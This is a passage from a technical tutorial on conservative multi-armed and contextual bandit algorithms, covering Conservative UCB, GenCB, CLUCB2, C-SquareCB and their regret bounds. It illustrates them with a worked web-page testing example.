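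Without the conversion, a learner with α = 0.1 and δ = 5% keeps 90% of the baseline's reward in 95% of runs, but by the same formula its guaranteed average is only 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%.

### Choosing the two numbers

Kazerouni and colleagues let the manager set α according to how much risk she is willing to take. She can calculate it from the largest loss the company can accept. Suppose Zonlex plans to test its pages on 10,000 visitors, who would bring in 5,000 with the default page, and can accept losing 200. Then α should be 200/5,000, or 0.04. With that value, the company can first try an unknown page in round 25. With α = 0.1, the permitted loss would reach 200 after only 4,000 visitors. If the company extends the test to 20,000 visitors, it has to choose α again, because 0.04 would permit a loss of 400.

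This calculation uses mean rewards. If the limit of 200 applies to actual cash, the company must also allow for random variation. If each click pays 1, the typical random deviation over 10,000 visitors is about 50. Reserving 100 of the 200 for this variation lowers α to 0.02 and moves the first trial to round 50. If the learner then uses its whole allowance, the final loss still has about a 2% chance of exceeding 200.

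The manager should consider how much a failed run could cost when she chooses δ. In the worst case, Zonlex loses the full 5,000. At δ = 5%, this could add up to 250 to the average loss, which is more than the company can afford. At δ = 0.1%, it adds at most 5. She should also consider the number of experiments, since δ applies to each run separately. A company that runs 50 such tests a year with δ = 0.1% has at most a 5% chance that any of them fails. Because lowering δ reduces exploration so little, she can choose a small δ and should give more thought to α.

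## How does an algorithm decide when it may explore?

In each round of most conservative algorithms, an ordinary learner that ignores the constraint proposes an action. The algorithm then makes a pessimistic estimate of the budget after that action. If the estimate is at least zero, it plays the action. Otherwise it plays the baseline, which adds to the budget. Alternating in this way usually loses less reward than playing the baseline for one long stretch and then exploring freely.

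The algorithms differ mainly in how they make the estimate. An overly optimistic estimate leads the learner to break the constraint, while a pessimistic one can keep it on the baseline long after exploration has become safe.

### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues built their algorithm, Conservative UCB, on the UCB rule. It needs to know the number K of alternatives to the baseline, the baseline's mean μ₀, the risk tolerance α and the failure probability δ. In round t it takes these steps:

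1. For each alternative, it computes the average reward over the s trials so far and a width, √(ψ(s)/s), where ψ(s) = 2 ln(Ks³/δ).
2. It sets the arm's upper bound to the average plus the width, and the lower bound to the average minus the width. If the lower bound comes out negative, it becomes zero, because mean rewards cannot be negative. Both bounds of the baseline equal μ₀.
3. It picks the arm J with the highest upper bound. An untried arm has an infinite upper bound.
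4. It estimates the budget after playing J, using the lower bound of every arm involved:

ξₜ = (sum of the lower bounds of the arms played in rounds 1 to t − 1) + (lower bound of J) − (1 − α) t μ₀.

5. If ξₜ is at least zero, it plays J. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

Step 4 also applies the current lower bounds to past rounds, so when new data raise a page's lower bound, the value credited to every earlier visit to that page rises immediately.

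The s³ in the width makes the ranges hold in every round at the same time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an arm's true mean lies below its range after s trials is at most δ/(Ks³). Over all K arms and all values of s, these chances add up to roughly δ, because 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is about 1.2.

The constraint holds as long as no true mean lies below its range. Each lower bound is then at most the true mean, so ξₜ is at most the true budget after playing J. The algorithm plays J only when ξₜ is at least zero, so the true budget is also at least zero after that play. If the algorithm plays the baseline instead, the true budget rises by αμ₀. Since the budget starts at zero, it never becomes negative.

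This argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm chose J, so the constraint would still hold if any other learner made the proposals. The UCB rule affects only how quickly the algorithm finds the best arm.

### The start of a run

In the earlier example of five pages, the baseline mean is 0.5, α = 0.1 and there are four alternatives. Suppose δ = 0.0001. The algorithm counts an untested page's reward as zero, so it first tries an alternative in round 10, when ξ reaches exactly zero.

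In round 11, ξ is back at −0.45 even if the tenth visitor clicked, because one click is too little evidence to raise the page's lower bound above zero. The learner needs another nine default visitors before its next trial, in round 20. This pattern continues until some page's lower bound rises above zero, which takes surprisingly long. The table shows the bounds for the good page if its observed average stays at 0.6.

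| Trials of the good page | Width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.87 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 142 | 0.599 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 3,085 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

After 141 trials the width is still 0.601, so the lower bound first becomes positive at 142. If every page's observed average equals its true mean, UCB will have tried each weak page about 74 times by then, bringing the total to 364 trials. At one trial every ten rounds, this takes 3,640 rounds.

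Exploration then speeds up. The next trial of the good page raises its guaranteed total (the number of trials times the lower bound) from 0.16 to 0.43. The trial also raises the required total by 0.45, leaving a shortfall of about 0.18, which fewer than four default visitors make up instead of nine. After about 820 trials, each further trial adds at least 0.45 to the guaranteed total, so the learner can keep showing the good page without returning to the default.

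Until round 3,640, however, the algorithm is far more conservative than the manager's constraint requires. The default page alone would have earned 1,820 by then, and the constraint requires 1,638. The algorithm's expected total is 1,812, so it has given up only 8 of the 182 it was allowed to lose, yet it estimates that almost none of this budget is left.

Part of this caution comes from the width formula, which allows for noise as large as that of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Rewards between 0 and 1 vary less, so half the width is enough. The good page's lower bound would then become positive after 29 trials, near round 740. A company that knows the range of its rewards should use it in the formula.

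Garcelon and colleagues measured how much regret such caution adds by testing a version of Conservative UCB that used the true budget instead of the estimate. That version had almost the same regret as UCB without any constraint, while the standard version had much more. In their simulation, satisfying the constraint added little regret, and most of the increase came from having to prove in advance that the constraint would hold.

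### When the baseline's mean is unknown

The baseline's mean μ₀ affects the budget through both what the learner earned in its baseline rounds and how much it needs in total. If the learner has played the baseline T₀ times before round t, these two effects combine into (T₀ − (1 − α)t) μ₀.

At α = 0.1, this term is negative whenever the learner has played the baseline in fewer than 90% of the rounds. A better baseline then makes the shortfall larger, so the pessimistic choice is the upper bound on the baseline's value. Wu and colleagues replace μ₀ with this bound and leave the rest of the test unchanged. If the baseline's share is 90% or more, the constraint holds whatever the other arms earn, so the test passes. The first trial therefore still happens in round 10, even though the learner has only a rough estimate of the default page's value.

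Not knowing μ₀ restricts exploration more in later trials. Suppose Zonlex has shown the default page to 600 of its first 999 visitors. If it knows that μ₀ is 0.5, the other pages need a guaranteed total of at least 150 for the next trial to pass. If it must estimate μ₀ from those 600 visits alone, the upper bound on μ₀ is about 0.82 and the required total rises to 245, which is more than the other 399 visits could deliver even if they all went to the best page. With records of 100,000 earlier visitors, the upper bound falls to 0.53 and the required total to 159. Wu and colleagues proved that regret grows at the same order even when μ₀ is unknown, but a company with good records should use them.

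### Counting the reward received

GenCB, the algorithm behind the received-reward guarantee of Du and colleagues, replaces the lower bounds for past rounds with the rewards that actually came in. It lets an ordinary bandit learner act if

(reward received from other arms) + (number of baseline rounds) × μ₀ ≥ (1 − α) t μ₀,

and otherwise plays the baseline. The proposed action counts as zero, and the learner can be UCB or any other bandit algorithm.

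Suppose the first trial, again in round 10, produces a click, for a reward of 1. The budget is then 1.00, which is enough for two more trials even if neither yields a reward. Conservative UCB would count the same click as zero and wait until round 20.

This difference adds up over a run. The 364 trials in the example above earn a total of about 174 on average and raise the required total by about 164, so on average they earn more than they add to the requirement. GenCB needs baseline rounds only to cover bad luck and the possibility that the next trial earns nothing. Conservative UCB used 3,276 baseline rounds for the same trials.

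Du and colleagues compared the two algorithms in simulations with 24, 72 and 144 arms, a baseline at 0.7 and alternatives spread evenly from 0.8 down to 0.2. GenCB had clearly lower regret, which they attribute to it playing the baseline less often. The comparison slightly favours GenCB because the two algorithms were meeting different constraints. A lucky streak on a weak page allows GenCB to try that page more, whereas Conservative UCB's constraint is on mean rewards, so lucky rewards do not allow it any extra exploration.

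The same check can protect a score other than reward. Du and colleagues also study investors who dislike fluctuations and score an option by ρ times its mean reward minus the variance. Switching between the baseline and other arms makes the rewards vary more, so even the baseline is not entirely safe. Their test leaves a margin for this added variance and works only if αρμ₀ is greater than 2. With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, ρ must exceed 40, so the baseline scores more than 20. The variance of rewards between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, so at this weight fluctuations hardly affect the protected score.

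### When the best action depends on the visitor

So far each page has had one mean for all visitors. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees information about the situation, such as whether the visitor is new, and the best action may depend on it. Testing every page separately on every kind of visitor would take far too long. A linear model avoids this by describing each combination of page and visitor with a list of d numbers, the feature vector φ. The mean reward is θ·φ, the sum of the features, each multiplied by an unknown weight from θ. Each trial provides information about the weights, and so about every action that shares those features.

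The uncertainty now concerns the whole list of weights. CLUCB, the algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues, fits an estimate θ̂ to the data by least squares and surrounds it with a confidence ellipsoid, which contains every θ that satisfies

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ β².

The matrix V is λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over the m exploratory rounds so far, where λ is a small positive constant that keeps the fit stable. V grows in the directions that the learner has tried often, and the ellipsoid is narrow there. In directions it has hardly tried, the ellipsoid stays wide. The radius is

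β = σ √(d ln((1 + (m + 1)D²/λ)/δ)) + √λ B,

where σ is the size of the noise, and D and B are known limits on the lengths of φ and θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie inside the ellipsoid in every round.

CLUCB proposes the action with the highest reward that any θ in the ellipsoid allows. It then finds the θ in the ellipsoid that gives the learner the lowest total, and plays the action if even that total meets the requirement. The proof, as for Conservative UCB, is that if the test passes for every θ in the ellipsoid, it passes for the true one.

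CLUCB uses a single worst θ for the whole run, which can give a higher lower bound on total reward than adding up a separate worst case for each round. Suppose the data show that a picture and a headline together are worth 1.0, but either could account for anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A page with only the picture might earn as little as 0.3, and so might a page with only the headline. But if one is worth 0.3, the other must be worth 0.7. One visit to each is therefore worth exactly 1.0, whereas adding the separate lower bounds would give 0.6.

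The learner can stop being cautious after enough trials. Over m trials, the uncertainty about their combined reward grows at roughly the square root of m, while the loss that α permits grows in proportion to m, so the permitted loss eventually covers the uncertainty. Kazerouni and colleagues proved that CLUCB plays the baseline only a limited number of times, however long the run.

The simulation used 100 actions with four features each and took the tenth-best action as the baseline. At δ = 0.001, CLUCB met the constraint for every α tested. The same learner without the test broke it in a large share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. CLUCB's average regret per round stayed flat while the algorithm kept to the baseline, then approached that of the unconstrained learner. The flat period lasted longer for smaller α.

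### What CLUCB2 improves

Garcelon and colleagues found two sources of needless caution in CLUCB, and their algorithm CLUCB2 addresses both. (Kazerouni and colleagues had used the same name for a version of their own algorithm that does not know the baseline's reward.)

The first is the lower estimate for past rounds. Like GenCB, CLUCB2 starts from the rewards it has received, but it wants to protect the total of mean rewards, so it subtracts a margin for luck. After m exploratory rounds, the margin is

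σ √(2mL) + 2L/3, where L = ln(3m²/δ).

In the Zonlex example, with σ = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the margin after 364 trials is about 142. The trials have yielded about 174, so the learner can count on about 32, compared with almost nothing under Conservative UCB. The margin also does not depend on the number of features, whereas CLUCB's uncertainty about the past grows with the square root of that number. CLUCB2 still needs the ellipsoid to evaluate its next action.

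The second source is that CLUCB considers only two actions, playing the baseline whenever the most promising action fails the test. Suppose the estimated budget is 0.1 and the most promising action is to show an untested page, which could use up 0.45. Another page's reward is estimated to lie between 0.4 and 0.7, so showing it would use at most 0.05. Showing that page is safe and, unlike another round on the default, provides information. CLUCB2 therefore tests every action and plays the one with the highest upper bound among those that pass, provided this bound is above the baseline's reward.

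Wu and colleagues had suggested a similar rule, falling back on the arm with the highest lower bound, but they expected a gain of at most a constant factor and left it out of their analysis. In experiments by Garcelon and colleagues, CLUCB2, which picks the most promising safe arm rather than the safest one, worked much better.

Those experiments covered 70 random problems with ten arms, a million rounds each and α = 0.05. On the problem where CLUCB2's approach helped least, it cut the regret of Conservative UCB by 51%. The new margin alone cut it by 43%, and the new choice rule alone by 12%. In a linear problem with 30 actions and 100 features, the reduction was 38%, nearly all of it from the choice rule, even though the margin should have helped most with so many features. On real ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 people, with α = 0.01, CLUCB2's regret was less than half of CLUCB's.

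Garcelon and colleagues could not show that these gains hold in general, and the regret bound they proved for CLUCB2 is of the same order as CLUCB's. For multi-armed bandits, Conservative UCB's worst-case performance is already close to the best possible, so the improvement must come from easier problems, which probably include most practical ones.

### Errors that cancel

In a linear problem where the baseline's reward is unknown, the learner has to estimate both its own reward and the baseline's. Kazerouni and colleagues compare a low estimate of what the learner has earned with a high estimate of what the baseline would have earned in the exploratory rounds. This is safe but often too strict, because the same weights determine both rewards.

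Cheng illustrates the problem with a candidate that is identical to the baseline. Suppose the data put the mean of both between 0.4 and 0.6. At α = 0.1, separate estimates combine the candidate's lowest value with the baseline's highest, giving 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14, so the test treats the candidate as a loss. In fact, playing it would add 10% of its mean to the budget, or at least 0.04. Cheng's test avoids this mistake by finding the single θ that minimizes the difference. It also repeats the calculation for the whole run in every round, so that pessimistic estimates from early rounds do not reduce the budget permanently.

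In Cheng's 200-round simulations, a learner using a test in the style of Kazerouni and colleagues played the baseline in 81.6% of rounds, compared with 0.5% for a learner with both changes. These learners started with 20 past observations of varied actions. When the past observations covered only the baseline, the figures were 83.8% and 12.1%. The runs were short and the rewards truly linear, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real data. The reason for the gain should still apply, because the geometry of the tests ensures that, on the same data, the joint test accepts every action that the separate test accepts.

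Separate estimates fail altogether when feedback consists only of comparisons. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb and colleagues applied CLUCB's test to their learner, which shows pairs of items. Comparisons don't reveal the overall level of utility, so a lower estimate of the total can stay loose no matter how much data the learner collects. They proved that this learner's regret can grow linearly with time, even if it is given the baseline's exact utility.

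Their own test measures the distance from the best item, which always scores 0.5. If the data show that a pair's average utility is within c of the best item's, the better item of the pair scores at least 0.5 − c/4. In the earlier example, the required score is about 0.24, so any pair whose average is within about one unit of the best item's utility passes even when the budget is empty.

They also changed the fallback to pair the baseline with the promising item whose comparison with the baseline is most uncertain. This pair is still safe and teaches the learner something, while pairing the baseline with itself would only produce a coin flip.

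### When the linear model is wrong

CLUCB's guarantee assumes that some list of weights θ describes the rewards exactly. The failure probability δ accounts for unlucky data but not for a wrong model. If no such θ exists, the ellipsoid cannot contain it, and more data only shrink the ellipsoid around the best linear fit.

Suppose a page with only a picture earns 0.5, and so does a page with only a headline. After thousands of visitors, a model that adds the two effects predicts almost exactly 1.0 for a page with both. But visitors find that page cluttered, and it earns 0.2. If the budget is empty, the test accepts the page because 1.0 exceeds the required 0.45, and the true budget falls to −0.25. The algorithm violates the constraint in a round where it had calculated that the chance of a violation was close to zero.

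Some tests are more exposed to this error than others. CLUCB2 uses the model only for the next action and counts the rewards actually received in past rounds, so the budget quickly shrinks when a page earns less than predicted. GenCB's test assumes that the next action earns nothing and needs no model. If the model is wrong, GenCB may learn poorly, but it still satisfies its constraint. This is a strong argument for GenCB when the baseline's reward is known and the other rewards cannot be negative.

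Research on wrong linear models has mostly looked at regret. According to *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017), the standard method tolerates small deviations from linearity. But any algorithm with optimal regret on perfectly linear problems has regret that grows in proportion to time on some problems where only a few actions deviate. The paper proposes testing for linearity first and, if the test fails, using ordinary UCB, which treats every action separately.

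Another remedy is to widen the confidence range. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) cites earlier work in which this limits the extra regret to about ε√d per round, where ε is the model's largest error and d is the number of features. With four features and an error of 0.05, that is 0.1 per round, the same as Zonlex loses by never leaving its default page. The paper shows that the standard method works well without this widening if the model's error at each action is proportional to how far the action falls short of the best one. This condition helps with regret but does little for a conservative constraint, because it allows the largest errors on bad actions, which the test has to exclude.

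### Regression in place of confidence ranges

Neural networks can represent rewards that no linear model can, but reliable confidence ranges for their predictions are hard to compute. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) presented two algorithms, C-SquareCB and C-FastCB, that don't need such ranges. Both algorithms use costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, and the learner's total cost may be at most 1 + α times the baseline's.

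The approach builds on *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020), which showed how to turn any online regression method into a contextual bandit algorithm. In each round, an online regression method predicts a number, then updates its predictor using the true value. Its regret, R, is the amount by which its total squared error exceeds that of the best function in a chosen class, such as all neural networks of a certain shape.

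C-SquareCB first predicts the cost of each of the K actions. It then picks an action at random by inverse gap weighting, which gives every action other than the one with the lowest predicted cost the probability

1/(K + γ × (its predicted cost − the lowest predicted cost)).

The action with the lowest predicted cost gets the remaining probability. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains, γ = 0 makes all actions equally likely, and a very large γ leaves only those with the lowest predicted cost. For five pages with predicted costs of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 and γ = 100, the probabilities are about 81%, 7%, 4%, 4% and 4%. C-SquareCB raises γ as it gains experience.

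The action then has to pass a test. The algorithm adds the predicted costs of its exploratory rounds, the predicted cost of the new action, the known costs of its baseline rounds and a safety margin. It plays the new action if the sum is at most 1 + α times what the baseline would have cost so far. After m exploratory rounds, the margin is

16 √(m (R + ln(4/δ))).

The margin replaces the confidence ranges. A predictor with low regret may be far off in any single round but not in most rounds, so the total of its predictions stays close to the total of the true costs.

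However, the constants in this margin are large. With a baseline cost of 0.5 per round and α = 0.1, the permitted excess after 10,000 rounds is 500. With δ = 0.0001 and R = 1, the lowest value the theorem allows, the margin uses up this excess after 84 exploratory actions that look about as good as the baseline. A learner that applied the formula literally would therefore play the baseline in over 99% of the rounds.

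The formula also has a small gap. Before the first exploratory round, the margin is zero because m is zero. If an untrained predictor estimates an action's cost at 0.5, the algorithm may play that action in round 1, although its true cost could be 1 and the limit is 0.55. Counting the proposed action in m would close the gap.

Deb and colleagues considered using the observed costs of past rounds, as CLUCB2 does with rewards. This would also have satisfied the constraint, but they could not then bound how often the algorithm plays the baseline, which their regret bound required. They proved that C-SquareCB satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − δ and that its regret over n rounds is on the order of √(KnR), plus a term for the baseline rounds that grows with KR/α. With a suitable neural network, R grows only logarithmically with n.

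C-FastCB measures prediction errors with a logarithmic loss. Its bound has L*, the total cost of the best policy, under the square root instead of the number of rounds n, so the improvement is largest when a nearly perfect policy exists. If the best policy has a cost of 0.01 per round, L* is 100 after 10,000 rounds, and the square root falls from 100 to 10.

Both algorithms still assume that the true cost function belongs to the chosen class. This is much more plausible for a large network than for a linear model, but the proof requires a network width on the order of n⁵, which for 5,000 rounds is about 3 × 10¹⁸ units per layer. The experiments used networks with a width of 100. Further tests with widths from 10 to 1,000 suggest that such networks learn well enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

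The algorithms also need the baseline's cost for every visitor, including those who saw another page. A second version accepts noisy estimates if they are right on average. Zonlex would need a separate method to predict what the old page would have earned from each visitor who saw a new one.

Deb and colleagues turned six public classification datasets into bandit problems for their experiments. In each of 5,000 rounds, the learner picked a class for an example and incurred a loss of 0.01 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong. On all six datasets, both algorithms had lower regret than a conservative linear learner based on CLUCB. On the four datasets for which the researchers report violations, the conservative versions satisfied the constraint, while the same algorithms without the test sometimes violated it.

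The baseline in these experiments was very weak, since it always chose the same class. With ten equally common classes, its average loss would be about 0.90 per round, the same as random guessing. At α = 0.1, the constraint would allow the learner an average loss of 0.99, so almost any learner would satisfy it. The results are good evidence that neural networks learn faster than linear models on such data, but much weaker evidence that the test would protect a good baseline.

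## How much learning does the constraint cost?

A conservative learner loses reward in two ways. In exploratory rounds, it tries arms that are worse than the best one, as any learner must. In baseline rounds, it plays the default although a better arm exists. It loses the baseline gap Δ0 in each baseline round, which is the difference in mean reward between the best arm and the baseline. For Zonlex, whose default page averages 0.5 and best page averages 0.6, Δ0 is 0.1. The loss from the constraint is therefore the number of forced baseline rounds times Δ0, and most of the theory is about counting those rounds.

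### Saving up before exploring

Zonlex's manager could keep the default page until even the worst later results couldn't break the constraint. On a five-year plan with α = 0.1, that would take four and a half years, leaving six months for experiments and no time to use their results.

BudgetFirst, a naive algorithm that Wu and colleagues analysed for comparison, shortens the wait by using UCB's regret guarantee. Over n rounds with K arms, UCB's regret stays below a limit R, which is on the order of √(Kn), ignoring logarithmic factors. BudgetFirst plays the baseline until its budget would cover a loss of R, then runs UCB without restriction. Each baseline round adds αμ₀ to the budget, so the wait is R/(αμ₀) rounds.

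If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a baseline round can lose up to 1, so the worst-case regret is also about R/(αμ₀). The constraint therefore multiplies UCB's regret by 1/(αμ₀), which for μ₀ = 0.5 is 20 at α = 0.1 and 200 at α = 0.01. With five arms, 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, R is 224 and the wait is about 4,470 rounds. Over a million rounds, the wait grows to about 44,700. At α = 0.01, the wait is about 44,700 rounds even for a run of 10,000, so the learner would never explore.

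Conservative UCB, which explores whenever its estimated budget allows, does much better. Wu and colleagues proved that its regret is at most on the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a logarithmic factor. UCB would incur the first term anyway. The constraint adds the second term, which grows with n only through L. Without L, the example gives 224 + 100 = 324 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 4,470 for BudgetFirst. After a million rounds the figures are about 2,340 and 44,700.

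These figures show how regret grows, but not how large it will be. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.0001, L is about 76, which raises the two terms to about 1,750 and 6,100. If a company never left its default page, its regret would be only 1,000. For a run of this length, the theorem therefore guarantees Zonlex no better result than keeping the default page.

Wu and colleagues also give a version of the added term that depends on the arms:

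(6L/(αμ₀)) × the sum over all alternatives of Δ0/max(Δᵢ, Δ0 − Δᵢ),

where Δᵢ is how far arm i falls short of the best arm. A clearly bad arm contributes little, because UCB soon discards it. Each of Zonlex's weak pages contributes 0.5 to the sum, and would contribute only 0.2 if it averaged 0.1 instead of 0.4. If the learner also has to estimate the baseline's mean, the 6 becomes a 7.

Wu and colleagues conclude that even a strict constraint adds little regret when the default is nearly optimal and most other arms are clearly worse, but their formula only partly supports this. The best alternative always contributes 1 to the sum, so the term the constraint adds never falls below 6L/(αμ₀), however close the default is to the best arm.

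### How large a budget exploration needs

Yang and colleagues found a sharper answer by asking how far an unconstrained learner can fall below the required total. Suppose the learner's regret after m exploratory rounds is at most C√m, where C depends on the problem. The best arm would have earned (μ₀ + Δ0)m in those rounds, so the learner has earned at least (μ₀ + Δ0)m − C√m. The constraint requires (1 − α)μ₀m. The shortfall is therefore at most

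C√m − (αμ₀ + Δ0)m.

The first part grows quickly at the start and then slows down, while the second grows steadily. The shortfall rises, reaches a peak and then disappears. Treating the expression as a quadratic in √m puts the peak at √m = C/(2(αμ₀ + Δ0)), where the shortfall is

C²/(4(αμ₀ + Δ0)).

This is the budget that exploration needs. Dividing it by αμ₀ gives the number of baseline rounds that build it up, and multiplying that number by Δ0 gives the added regret:

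C²Δ0/(4αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ0)).

For a bandit with five arms, C² is about 5, again ignoring constants and logarithms. At α = 0.1, the shortfall peaks at 8.3 after about 56 exploratory rounds and disappears after 222. From then on, exploration makes up for its own losses. The table repeats the calculation for other risk tolerances.

| Risk tolerance α | Budget needed | Baseline rounds | Added regret |
|---|---|---|---|
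| 0.2 | 6.3 | 63 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 167 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 400 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 11.9 | 2,380 | 238 |

The budget hardly depends on α and cannot exceed 12.5 here. A strict constraint slows learning because the baseline builds up this budget slowly. At α = 0.01, each default visitor adds only 0.005.

None of these figures depends on the length of the run. The original analysis of BudgetFirst did not show this because it set aside enough for n rounds of regret at once. A learner cannot lose that much immediately, and by the time it has lost that much, the constraint's allowance and the gains from better arms have more than covered the loss. Yang and colleagues' algorithm, Budget-Exploration, has the same two stages as BudgetFirst, but its first stage lasts only as long as the new calculation requires.

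Budget-Exploration requires the value of Δ0, which is what Zonlex wants to find out. If the manager overestimates it, the first stage is too short and the learner may break the constraint. She could avoid this risk by setting Δ0 to zero when calculating the budget, which gives C²/(4α²μ₀²) baseline rounds. That is 500 rounds at α = 0.1, which is still manageable, but 50,000 at α = 0.01.

Alternating between exploration and the baseline avoids the problem. Yang and colleagues proved that LCBCE has the same order of regret without being given Δ0, provided that its lower confidence bounds approach the true means quickly enough. With UCB as its learner, LCBCE works almost exactly like Conservative UCB, so the improvement is mainly in the analysis. Part of that improvement already appears in Wu and colleagues' proof. They bound the best arm's use of the budget by L/(4(αμ₀ + Δ0)), the same expression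 with L in place of C², and then drop αμ₀ to simplify the result.

The calculation also applies to linear models, where C is roughly the number of features d. With four features, the learner needs about 533 baseline rounds at α = 0.1, regardless of the number of actions. A learner that treated 100 actions as separate arms would need about 3,330.

GenCB, which counts received rewards instead of lower bounds, also has an added regret that does not grow with the run, without even a logarithm of n in the bound. Du and colleagues proved this by looking at the last round in which the algorithm plays the baseline, when the received total must have been too low to allow exploration. The rewards from exploratory rounds grow in proportion to their number, while regret and bad luck grow more slowly, so on average the total cannot still be too low after many such rounds.

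### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

Yang and colleagues turned the same argument around to prove a lower bound. Take any algorithm that satisfies the constraint and look only at its exploratory rounds. Its choices in those rounds are those of an ordinary bandit learner, and for every such learner there is some set of arms on which its regret reaches at least ξ√m, where ξ is a constant that depends on the type of problem. The shortfall then reaches at least ξ²/(4(αμ₀ + Δ0)). Only baseline rounds can cover it, so the algorithm must play at least

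ξ²/(4αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ0))

of them, and each loses Δ0. The bound applies once the run is long enough to contain this many rounds. It has the same form as the upper bound, so apart from constants and logarithms nobody can improve on it in the worst case. For linear bandits it shows that the regret bounds Kazerouni, Garcelon and their colleagues had proved for their algorithms were already of the best possible order.

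The constants in the lower and upper bounds are far apart, however. For bandits, the lower-bound proof uses ξ = √(K − 1)/27, which guarantees less than one baseline round in the example at α = 0.1. For the upper bound, Yang and colleagues cite a standard regret bound for UCB of about 8√(Kn ln n). Using it for 10,000 rounds raises C² from 5 to almost 3,000, and the required number of baseline rounds from 167 to about 98,000. The theory reliably predicts that the constraint's effect on learning grows as α falls and levels off as the run gets longer, but a manager can't use it to predict whether there will be ten baseline rounds or ten thousand.

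An earlier lower bound by Wu and colleagues looks stronger. Under this bound, the worst-case regret is at least the larger of K/(51αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7 (51 and 7 are rounded). The first expression lacks the factor Δ0/(αμ₀ + Δ0), which is always below 1 and makes Yang and colleagues' bound smaller.

The two results are consistent, given the conditions of the earlier one. Suppose α = 0.001, so that Zonlex may lose only 5 over 10,000 visitors. In Wu and colleagues' hard case, either all four alternative pages are worse than the default by 0.2, or one of them is better by 0.2. The learner needs at least about six visitors per page to tell these possibilities apart reliably. If all four pages are worse, these trials lose about 5, the whole allowance. A learner that keeps to the constraint therefore cannot always find the better page when it exists.

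In this case αμ₀ is 0.0005 and Δ0 is 0.2, so the missing factor is almost 1. Yang and colleagues show that this factor exceeds 0.9 whenever the first expression is larger than the second. For Zonlex's four alternatives and 10,000 visitors, the first expression is larger only when α is below about 0.0056.

The factor matters outside this range. If the best page beat the default by only 0.005, the formula would give about 455 baseline rounds at α = 0.1, but the learner would lose only 2.3 in total over those rounds. If the default is very poor, better arms make up the shortfall sooner, so the learner needs fewer baseline rounds but loses more in each. The total loss never exceeds C²/(4αμ₀), which is 25 in this example. The constraint therefore causes the smallest loss when a company's present strategy is already good, which is also when the company has the most to protect.

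### What simulations show

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on the five-page example and averaged each data point over about 4,000 runs. One experiment fixed the run length at 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1, while the other fixed α at 0.1 and varied the run length.

As α approached zero, Conservative UCB's regret rose increasingly above that of unconstrained UCB. At α = 0.1, the difference faded over long runs until Conservative UCB did nearly as well as UCB. Both results are consistent with added regret that depends on α but hardly on the number of rounds. Not knowing the default's mean made little difference. BudgetFirst did worse because it had to build up a large budget before exploring.

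Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm by Lattimore, had very low regret. It scores arms much as UCB does, but favours the default by lowering the alternatives' scores relative to the default's. Wu and colleagues set it to meet the constraint only in the last round, and it broke the constraint in the early rounds by exploring too much, so Zonlex could not have used it. It also requires the default's mean and the length of the run in advance.

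Deb and colleagues measured how much the constraint increases regret for learners that see only which of two items a user prefers. They ran each test for 10,000 rounds on 50 random problems. In a linear problem with 50 items and α = 0.05, the conservative learner had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained one, and always playing the baseline led to 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret. In a nonlinear problem with 40 items and a stricter α of 0.02, the conservative learner had 2.69 times the regret of the unconstrained one, and always playing the baseline led to 2.47 times the conservative learner's regret.

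Most of the extra regret in the nonlinear problem came in the early rounds, when the unconstrained learner was breaking the constraint. With α at 0.05 or more, or with only ten items, the conservative learner matched or beat the unconstrained one. These ratios are encouraging, but the theorems do not cover the tuned learners that produced them. The added term proved for this kind of feedback does not grow with the length of the run in the linear case, but it rises with 1/α² instead of 1/α. Whether a better algorithm could avoid this was left open.

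### When an adversary chooses the rewards

So far each arm has had a fixed mean reward. But visitors' tastes change, and a competitor might click on pages to mislead the learner. The adversarial bandit model covers such cases by making no assumption about how the rewards arise. Its guarantees hold for every reward sequence, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm but cannot predict its random choices.

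Wu and colleagues keep the default's reward fixed at μ₀, let an adversary choose all the other rewards, and apply the same check as GenCB. The regret added by the constraint rises from the order of KL/(αμ₀) to the order of KL²/(αμ₀)². If K = 5, μ₀ = 0.5 and logarithmic factors are ignored, it increases from 100 to 2,000 at α = 0.1, and from 1,000 to 200,000 at α = 0.01.

With fixed means, a learner that finds the best arm gains Δ0 per round over the baseline, which helps cover the shortfall. The budget calculation suggests that the extra factor arises because an adversary can withhold these gains by making every alternative poor while the learner explores. The budget then has to cover the peak of C√m − αμ₀m, which is C²/(4αμ₀), and dividing by αμ₀ again puts (αμ₀)² in the denominator. The adversary could also make one arm excellent just when the learner has to return to the default, so that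 every forced baseline round loses a lot.

Nobody had shown that an adversary can fully do both. In 2016 Wu and colleagues wrote that the higher cost could come from a poor algorithm, a loose analysis or a harder problem, and left the question open. An adversary can choose fixed means, so the cost cannot be lower than in the ordinary case. If the problem is harder, the difficulty must come from the early rounds. Lattimore had already given an algorithm for the adversarial case that limits regret to B relative to one arm, and to about nK/B times a logarithm relative to every other arm. Setting B to αμ₀n, the loss that α permits by the end, gives K/(αμ₀) times a logarithm, without the square. But this algorithm, too, may break the constraint before the end.

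### Baselines that explore by themselves

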